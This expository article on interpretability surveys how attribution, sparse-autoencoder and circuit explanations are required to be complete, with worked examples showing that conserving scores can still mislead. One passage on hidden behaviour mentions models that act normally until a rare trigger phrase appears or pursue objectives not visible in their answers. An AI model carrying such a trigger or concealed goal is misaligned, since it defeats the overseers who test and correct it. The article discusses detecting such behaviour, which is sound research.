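# Completeness requirements in interpretability and their cost in faithfulness

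## What does it mean for an explanation to account for everything?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained AI models, especially neural networks, arrive at their outputs. Training builds these models automatically, and their developers usually do not know what methods the models have learned. Many interpretability techniques have a completeness requirement, a rule that an explanation must leave nothing out. Depending on the technique, scores for the parts of an input may have to add up to the model's output, a translation of the model's internal state into simpler elements may have to reproduce that state, or a diagram of the working parts may have to contain every part the model uses. Researchers can check these requirements by measurement, which is much of their appeal, but an explanation can pass the check and still describe the model wrongly.

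### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting every negative number to zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer that algorithm.

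A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its final output is a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An image classifier gives each category a logit. Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a shared running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

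A much-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Over a large set of such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

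Inspecting activations shows what information is present at some point in a network. To learn whether the network uses that information, researchers use ablation. They replace the activity of one part with something uninformative, run the rest as usual, and see how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the activity from a different input, and the choice matters a lot. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on a head's usual level of activity. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which erase the particular name a head was carrying but preserve the fact that it carries a name.

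The choice of replacement values can determine the result. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) identified a set of attention heads that a language model uses to learn arbitrary labels from examples in its prompt. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages from ordinary text, their set performed no better than a random set of the same size. When they used averages from closely matched prompts instead, the test distinguished the two sets.

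### Three demands

Attribution methods give each input, or each internal part, a score for its contribution to one output. Conservation is the requirement that these scores add up to the output, or to its difference from the output at a baseline, a reference input representing the absence of information. Other names for it are completeness, efficiency and summation-to-delta. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list an all-zero input, the population average and a blurred image among the common baselines, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Conservation constrains only the sum, so a total of 10 could be split as 7 and 3 or as 3 and 7. It also doesn't establish how the parts acted together or what they would do on another input. Gao and Gao added up the contributions of all heads and MLPs and matched the model's own logit within 0.05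 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). They call this an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness, the property of describing the computation the model actually performs. Every component writes into the same running total, so the sum is correct whatever the components are doing.

The reconstruction requirement applies to descriptions of the activations themselves. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so a list of neurons describes activations poorly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active directions, drawn from a much larger learned set. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it matches one concept, such as mentions of a programming language. Added together, the features should reproduce the original activation. Researchers often report the reconstruction error as the fraction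 of variance unexplained. This measures numerical closeness at one place in the network, but does not show whether later layers use the features or what information the error contains. An error that is small on average may still hold the information on which one rare behaviour depends. Zhao warns that good reconstruction does not imply that the features explain a particular behaviour, and that a feature with convincing example texts may be irrelevant to it.

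A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one task. It is complete if it contains every component the model uses for that task. Wang and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John task to 26 attention heads, including some that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated all of these copying heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do the copying took over. A complete circuit has to include these backup heads too. A circuit can meet this requirement even if researchers are wrong about what its components do. Completeness also depends on which examples and kinds of component are studied. In this case, the sentences came from 15 templates, and the circuit covers only attention heads, with all the MLPs left running.

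### Completeness and its neighbours

Completeness is easy to confuse with sufficiency and minimality, and an example from Wang and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the right answer. One sub-circuit is sufficient because it reproduces the behaviour without the other, but it is not complete because the model uses both. The pair is complete, and it is also minimal because each component makes a difference once the other sub-circuit is removed. Adding an irrelevant head to the pair would leave the circuit complete but no longer minimal.

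An explanation can be complete and accurate but still unreadable. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network always exists, since one can print every parameter and mathematical operation. For ResNet, a common image classifier, that would mean about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations per image. No one could learn from this printout why the network classified a photograph as a dog.

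An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Someone could list both sub-circuits in the example above but say that they parse grammar when they actually match repeated words. The list would be complete, but the explanation would be unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but incomplete if it correctly describes how one sub-circuit works and leaves out the other.

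Researchers made this distinction before they studied circuits in language models. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed two terms from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if everything it can derive is true and complete if it can derive every truth. For explanations, they took soundness to mean "nothing but the truth" and completeness to mean "the whole truth". An explanation loses soundness when it replaces the system's real reasoning with a simpler model, and completeness when it reports only some of that reasoning.

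Kulesza and colleagues tested soundness and completeness separately on 17 people, each of whom received up to eight song recommendations with explanations on paper. The recommender used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Some participants saw explanations based on those trees, and others saw a simplified version, which in the most extreme case used a single property such as loudness. The explanations also varied in how much of the system they covered. Participants who got the soundest and fullest explanations understood the recommender best, with three of the top four scores. Those who got full but oversimplified explanations had the second-best understanding on average, but trusted the explanations least. Those who got sound but partial explanations had some of the poorest understanding, and the researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

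That ranking is tentative because each group had only four or five people. Participants also hardly distinguished soundness from completeness when asked to rate them separately. Those who got the complete but oversimplified explanations rated them slightly more sound than complete, when the opposite was true. The researchers knew this only because they had built the recommender.

Five years later, Gilpin and colleagues defined completeness differently, as accurate description of how a system operates. An explanation is more complete in their sense when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This definition combines telling the whole truth with telling nothing but the truth. They contrasted completeness with interpretability, meaning how easily a person can understand a description, and expected the two goals to conflict. They considered it unethical to offer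 a simplified description to win trust if users cannot understand its limits.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates a model's reasoning and so loses some of it by definition, which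 is a problem for anyone who requires explanations to be complete. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "completeness". *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) uses it for how widely an explanation generalises, measured for instance by the share of cases to which it applies. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses it for how sufficient a set of concepts is for explaining a model's behaviour. A claim that an explanation is complete therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition is being used.

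"Faithfulness" needs even more care, because circuit papers use it for a number. Wang and colleagues measured it as the gap in performance between the circuit running alone and the full model. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also defines faithfulness as a difference between the circuit's output and the model's, and measures it by comparing probabilities and task accuracy. The share of performance that a circuit reproduces is better called a faithfulness score, and it is evidence of sufficiency under one choice of ablation.

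A circuit's performance score can fall below zero or exceed the original model's, whereas a description can only range from wholly false to wholly true, so the score doesn't measure how true a description is. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports values from 0.42 down to −0.85 for circuits on the name task in GPT-2. Gao and Gao's largest circuit for one model outperformed the intact model by 0.89 nats on one kind of label, because many of the heads outside the circuit suppress the right answer.

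### Two models with two switches

Much of the trouble with explanations that account for everything appears even in models small enough to write out in full. The two models below each have one output and two switches, A and B, which are either off (0) or on (1). The AND model outputs 1 only if both switches are on, so its output is A × B. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one switch is on, so its output is A + B − A × B.

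| Switch A | Switch B | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models differ only when exactly one switch is on. They simplify arrangements that Chen and colleagues looked for inside language models, in which several components feed into another. In their experiments, AND arrangements often joined paths that had different functions and were all necessary, while OR arrangements typically joined backup paths for the same function.

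### Behaviour that ordinary testing does not show

People often photograph fish in the hands of whoever caught them. Sharkey and colleagues cite research in which image models identified fish by the fingers holding them. More photographs like these would not expose this reliance on fingers, because the models would still answer correctly. A picture of a fish in open water, or of a hand holding something else, might expose it, but a tester would first have to think of trying it.

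Reliance on the fingers is an example of hidden behaviour, meaning something a model does or aims at that ordinary testing does not reveal. Other examples have higher stakes, such as a model that behaves normally until a rare phrase appears in its input, or one with an objective that does not show in its answers.

Investigators who insist on a full account hope it will have to include the anglers' fingers somewhere, whether as a share of the fish logit, as a feature or as part of a circuit. This is reasonable, because an explanation that is allowed to omit things could omit the fingers. Zhao makes the related point that a circuit that explains a model's average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only on unusual prompts, and that in safety work such an omission can be more serious than a few redundant parts. But the scores can add up even when the fingers' share is credited to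 the fish. An SAE can reconstruct almost all of an activation and still lose the part that mattered, and a circuit tested only on anglers' photographs may look complete when it is not. It is therefore unclear whether demanding a full account exposes hidden behaviour or produces accounts that add up but still miss it.

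## Why do attribution methods make contributions add up to the output?

Conservation has a precedent in economics. Economists have long compared rules for dividing a project's cost among several parties, whose shares must add up to the full cost, and two of the four best-known attribution methods come directly from that work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat conservation as a check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. If one applicant's premium is 300 dollars above a reference customer's, each score is an amount of money and the scores add up to 300 dollars. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that conservation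 gives meaning to the size and sign of scores, which may otherwise only rank the inputs. With conservation, a score of +50 for age means that age raised the premium by 50 dollars.

### Four ways to divide an output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its share of the output, called its relevance, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

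Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers. Each layer's total therefore equals f(x), the model's output for input x, except for shares that go to biases, the constants that many layers add. Because this holds at every layer, researchers can stop at an intermediate layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application to transformers, stopped at the attention heads to measure how much each one mattered.

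DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, also works backwards, but it divides a difference. It runs the model on the input x and on a baseline x′ and records how much every unit changed. For a non-linear unit it uses the slope between the two runs, meaning the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Multiplying slopes and weights along each route from input i to the output, and adding up the routes, gives a multiplier mᵢ. The scores and their sum are

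Cᵢ = mᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ),  Σᵢ Cᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as input i alone changes. It averages this gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance that input i travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For integrated gradients, conservation follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output a fraction t of the way along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. By the chain rule, g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradients taken at that point on the line. Each term is the rate at which one input is changing the output. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores IGᵢ, and integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).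 The argument holds for any reasonably smooth path and almost any network. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Shapley values date from the game theory of the 1950s, and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method made them popular in machine learning in 2017. The inputs join one at a time, each receives credit for the change in output when it joins, and the method averages these credits over all n! possible orders of n inputs. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, the score is

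φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In any single order, the changes lead step by step from the output with no inputs present to the output with all of them, so they add up to the difference between the two, and so do the averages. In the AND model, which needs both switches on, the second switch to join gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each switch one half.

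Someone still has to decide how to represent a missing input, which Sarpong and Commey say is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) if values from a baseline x′ replace the missing inputs, and to f(x) minus an average output if random draws from the data replace them.

### What the requirement catches

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to illustrate why contributions should add up to the output. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient there gives x no credit, even though x, the only input, produced the whole output.

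Conservation rules this answer out because the single score must equal f(2) − f(0) = 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so integrated gradients multiplies the average, one half, by the distance of 2 to get 1. DeepLIFT also gives 1, using the slope between the two runs, which is one half.

This problem, called saturation, is common because a network's output often levels off once there is plenty of evidence. In the OR model, which needs only one switch on, turning either switch down slightly when both are on doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this insensitivity makes plain gradients focus on irrelevant features in real image classifiers.

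Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that with several inputs, a conserving method could still credit inputs that never changed and give no credit to the only one that differs from the baseline. Integrated gradients avoids this because each input's attribution includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for an unchanged input.

Checking whether the contributions add up correctly can also reveal mistakes. If they don't with integrated gradients, the calculation may have used too few steps. With LRP, relevance may have reached an operation for which the software had no proper rule, so the explanation is missing one route through the network.

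### How far the axioms narrow the choice

Sundararajan and colleagues combined conservation with three other conditions. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same scores if they give the same output on every input. Linearity requires that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The last condition requires zero credit for any input that the function does not depend on. They stated that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, meet all four conditions, and that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

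LRP and DeepLIFT break implementation invariance because slopes between two runs do not obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. It is less clearly a defect when the goal is to learn how a network computes its output, since two networks can produce identical outputs by different steps.

The uniqueness claims later had to be corrected. The first claim relied on Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost-sharing, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction applies to neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample, a method that uses a path that doubles back on itself. The method meets all four conditions, yet it can give an input a negative score even when raising any input never lowers the output. They restored the theorem by adding a condition that forbids such scores. The corrected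 result covers averages over many paths as well as single paths, provided that no path doubles back.

In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second claim. The symmetry condition only covers cases where interchangeable inputs have equal values, and some paths follow the straight line in those cases but bend in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap by also requiring that scores stay the same when the units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

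Shapley values also satisfy the corrected theorem, because they average over n! paths, but they can disagree sharply with integrated gradients. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs at 2, integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of the output, while Shapley values give it half. Both methods' scores add up to the output in each example, so conservation and its companion axioms do not single out one answer. Separate impossibility theorems also limit what such scores can reveal.

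### Where transformers lose relevance

LRP's basic rule suits layers that multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, but transformers have two components that do more. An attention head uses softmax to turn raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then takes a weighted average of information from different positions. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation.

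In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) examined the common default of setting each activation's relevance to its value times its gradient. These products sum to the output if scaling all the inputs scales the output by the same factor. Layer normalisation cancels scaling, so doubling its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged and the products sum to nearly zero. Ali and colleagues proved that the fraction of relevance that remains is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

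In attention heads, contributions fail to add up for a different reason. Each input affects the result twice, through the information being averaged and through the weights that multiply it. The AND model shows how multiplication causes the error. When both switches are on, each has a gradient of 1 and gets a contribution of 1, so the contributions total 2 when the output is 1. In an attention head, the error depends on how the raw attention scores vary with the information, so some heads receive too much relevance and others too little.

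The fix was to treat the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants while computing the explanation. Attention and normalisation then become weighted sums, which LRP can handle. In the AND model, this amounts to treating one switch as a fixed weight and giving the other all the credit.

Ali and colleagues first checked whether the scores added up to the model's output. In a sentiment classifier and a digit classifier, the repaired scores roughly did, with small gaps that they explained by biases. Without the repairs, the digit classifier's sums tended to fall as its outputs rose. They then tested how well the scores ranked inputs by replacing every word in a text with a placeholder and restoring the words from highest score to lowest, while tracking the probability of the correct class. On short film-review sentences, the area under the probability curve was 0.847 without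 repairs, 0.855 with the attention repair, 0.907 with the normalisation repair and 0.908 with both. The combination did best on all nine datasets. The attention repair alone made no difference or made results slightly worse on three of them.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that treating attention weights as fixed doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Their method, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the weights. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so each switch in the AND model gets one half.

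At softmax, however, AttnLRP does not pass all the relevance back to the inputs. Softmax over N positions outputs 1/N for each even when all its inputs are zero, so AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to a constant term that acts like a bias. Earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the inputs, including some equal to zero, and the next step then divided by a number close to zero. In an example about Mount Everest, this produced scores as large as ±10¹⁵, and the resulting map looked like random noise. AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

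Whether AttnLRP conserves relevance depends partly on what is counted. Achtibat and colleagues count the relevance assigned to the constant as preserved, although it never reaches an input. Attribution graphs similarly include their unexplained part as error nodes.

### Conservation or better rules?

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by replacing parts of an input, once from the most important to the least and once in reverse. The area between the two resulting curves is larger when a method ranks the parts well. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 and for an image classifier. Achtibat and colleagues call the method of Ali and colleagues CP-LRP.

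| Method | What the scores sum to | Film reviews | Next word | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | No fixed total in transformers | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | Difference from baseline | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | Difference from baseline | – | – | 4.71 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | No fixed total | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 |
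| CP-LRP | Output, less biases | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | Output, less biases | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | Output, less biases and softmax constants | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

These tests use only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number would change the total but not the result. A correct total therefore cannot by itself explain a better result. Conservation inside the network could help, because it affects how relevance divides between parallel routes. In many transformers, information can either pass through a normalised block or bypass it along the residual stream. If normalisation destroys the relevance on one route, the other looks too important. This is probably part of why repairing normalisation improved Ali and colleagues' results so much.

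Other gains had little to do with conservation. The γ-rule in the table gives positive contributions extra weight, which reduces noise in image models. It passes on the same total as the ordinary rule, yet it raised CP-LRP's image result from 2.53 to 6.06. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which has no fixed total, beat integrated gradients in all three tests. That comparison puts integrated gradients at a slight disadvantage, because Achtibat and colleagues used only 20 steps, the bottom of the recommended range, and its contributions may not have added up to the required total.

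AttnLRP also did better than CP-LRP while passing less relevance to the inputs. The gap was widest on Mixtral, a language model that routes text through specialised sub-networks. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, AttnLRP's top-scoring token fell within the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, a more standard model, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's additional softmax and gating operations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers also lacked a rule for the activation functions inside MLPs.

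Relevance patching, a method for finding circuits, separates the two influences further. Researchers usually test a component with activation patching, which replaces its activity with activity from a different input. Doing this for every component is slow, so they often approximate the result by multiplying the change in activity by the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. On 100 pairs of Mary-and-John sentences, this raised the correlation with activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two attribution methods, because activation patching actually intervenes on the model. The improvement came from propagation rules that researchers had designed partly with conservation in mind, but it didn't require the scores to sum to the output, since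 relevance patching multiplies the coefficient by a change in activity.

The total is most clearly useful for finding faults. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) studied image transformers that merge neighbouring patches or restrict attention to small windows, operations for which AttnLRP has no rules. When they applied AttnLRP anyway, the relevance reaching the input was zero in four of five models and 3.08 times the output in the fifth. One possible cause is that the software silently skips its rule for a normalisation layer, so they added a check that stops the program when this happens. The highest-scoring pixel still fell on the correct object in 80% to 98% of images, so the usual localisation test would have missed the fault.

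HiLRP builds its rules from four basic types of operation, so most new model designs need no new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) similarly uses rules for each operation the software records. HiLRP put the highest-scoring pixel on the object in 96% to 98% of images, but its pixel scores summed to only 13% to 77% of the output. On one model, the unbalanced version located objects slightly better than the balanced one, at 98% against 96%. Nishankar and colleagues also found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 29% of the relevance, while fixing the attention weights kept 82%, yet the softmax rule located objects better in a standard image transformer. An imbalance can therefore reveal a fault in the calculation without showing that the explanation highlights the wrong part of the image.

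A correct total is even weaker evidence because any scores with a nonzero sum can be rescaled to produce it. Suppose a method assigns three words random scores of 5, 3 and 2 when the model's output is 4. Multiplying each score by 0.4 gives 2, 1.2 and 0.8, which sum to 4 but are as arbitrary as before. One of the earlier transformer methods that Achtibat and colleagues reviewed did something comparable inside the network, using a separate normalisation step to restore conservation after each attention product. Checking the total is useful when the calculation could have produced a different one, but if a method adjusts its scores to fit, the total will be correct whether or not the scores describe the model.

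## Can contributions that add up still mislead?

Contributions that add up can still mislead, as the AND and OR models show. Suppose both switches are on and the baseline has both off. Each model outputs 1, compared with 0 at the baseline, so the two contributions must sum to 1. Each switch has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, although the credit goes to the second switch turned on in the AND model and to the first in the OR model. But turning off one switch changes the AND model's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the OR model's output at 1.

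| | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both switches on | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one switch turned off | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each switch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients score of each switch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output from turning off either switch | 1 | 0 |

Another conserving method would not help, because the switches are interchangeable and any method that treats interchangeable inputs alike has to split the total of 1 equally between them. The drops in the last row distinguish the models, but they add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, so a conserving method cannot use them as contributions.

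The scores don't show the interaction between the switches, which is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. With both switches off at first, turning on one switch in the AND model leaves the output at 0 and turning on both raises it to 1, so the interaction is +1. In the OR model, turning on either switch or both raises the output to 1, so the interaction is 1 − 2 = −1. Shapley values add half the interaction to each switch's separate effect, which gives 0 + 0.5 in the AND model and 1 − 0.5 in the OR model. Both equal 0.5, so the score alone doesn't show which model it came from.

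Contributions that add up could still mislead a fairness audit. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberately simple admissions model that computes g + d − 2gd and admits applicants with a positive result. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 for department 1 and −1 for the other department. A woman applying to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there gets −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and is admitted. If g and d are independent and average zero among applicants, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both zero. Her gender raises the result by 1 when it is added before department and lowers it by 1 when it is added after, so its average contribution is zero. The scores correctly sum to her result of 0, but an auditor who looked only at them would miss the discrimination.

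Kumar and colleagues found the same cancellation in a decision tree they trained on real sensor data to predict whether an office was occupied. For one light level at ten in the morning, the tree predicted a probability of 0.01, compared with an average of 0.24. Adding the light level first raised the prediction from 0.24 to 0.40, while adding it after the hour lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01. These changes of +0.16 and −0.24 average to −0.04, so light looks unimportant even though it had a large effect in either order.

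### Different scores under the same rule

People often expect changing a high-scoring input to have a large effect, and they may also expect the scores to account for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a saliency map, which gives each input one score, cannot in general meet both expectations.

The proof concerns piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and apply one linear rule, w·x + b, within each region. Srinivas and Fleuret's first condition, weak dependence on the input, requires the scores to depend only on the region's rule, not on where in the region the input lies. Their second condition, completeness, requires only that the output can be calculated from the scores and the input. This is broader than conservation, since scores that sum to the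 output always meet it.

With D inputs, a linear rule is defined by D + 1 numbers, which are its D weights and a constant b, the bias. Under weak dependence, the D scores depend only on those numbers. If the scores vary continuously with the weights and bias, at least two different rules must therefore receive identical scores. Completeness then requires the two rules to give the same output at every point in the region, because the output is calculated from the scores and the input. But two linear rules that agree throughout a region are the same rule, which is a contradiction. With one input, for example, the rules 2x and 2x + 5 have the same slope but different constants, and a single score cannot record both a slope and a constant.

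Explaining a difference from a baseline does not generally avoid the problem, because the input and the baseline usually lie in regions with different constants. The exceptions are networks without biases and cases where both points are in the same region.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a baseline of (0, 0) and a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

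| Input | Output | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Gradients at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |

Two thirds of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) falls under the first rule, where x₁ has a gradient of 1, and one third falls under the second, where it has a gradient of 3. The average gradient is 5/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 1.5 gives x₁ a contribution of 2.5. Only a quarter of the path to (4, 4) falls under the first rule, so x₁ gets the larger contribution there. At all three points, though, a small increase in x₁ has three times the effect of the same increase in x₂.

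The scores for (1.5, 1.5) are arithmetically correct. As the inputs rose from zero, x₂ added more of the 6 than x₁ did. The scores mislead only someone who uses them to predict the effect of a further change.

Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to give credit to the biases as well as the inputs. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) xᵢ + Σₖ (∂f/∂bₖ) bₖ

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. The terms add up to the output exactly, without a baseline, and the gradients and bias terms stay the same throughout a region. For the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, conservation over inputs alone requires x to receive the whole output. The full decomposition gives x nothing and credits the outer constant with 1. This agrees with the fact that a small change in x has no effect there, and it still adds up.

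But a long list of bias terms is hard to read, so Srinivas and Fleuret turned it into a picture by taking absolute values, rescaling each layer's terms to the size of the image and adding them together. They acknowledge that the resulting map, FullGrad, is itself a saliency map and cannot satisfy both conditions. Blackening the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed an image classifier's output less than blackening those ranked lowest by four other methods. This result supports the map more than the exact decomposition behind it. The same processing worked poorly for choosing which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, a task where the sign of each contribution matters.

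### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked how much people can learn from attributions about what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, a question researchers call recourse. A hospital may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays reacts to a watermark, a spurious feature that the model should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

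They set the question up as a hypothesis test. The test concerns an input x, one of its values xⱼ, and a small range around that value. Under the null hypothesis, the model's output behaves one way within the range, such as rising with xⱼ, and under the alternative it behaves another way, such as falling. The user sees only the attributions and rejects the null with a probability that depends on them. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are measured for the worst case among all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis.

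Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the null 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two figures sum to 1. The theorem is that a user of a conserving and linear attribution method cannot do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, a method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-input functions, it gives each input the same score it would give if that input's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy conservation and linearity.

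The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the small range around xⱼ. An all-black image does this for any pixel that is not already nearly black. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave as either hypothesis specifies inside the range and follow simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of modest size usually meet this requirement.

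The proof constructs two models that the user cannot tell apart. If a model uses only xⱼ, every other input gets a score of zero, so conservation fixes the score of xⱼ at the model's output minus its baseline output. The hypothesis specifies the model's behaviour only near xⱼ, and the baseline lies further away. Raising or lowering the output at the baseline can therefore give xⱼ any score.

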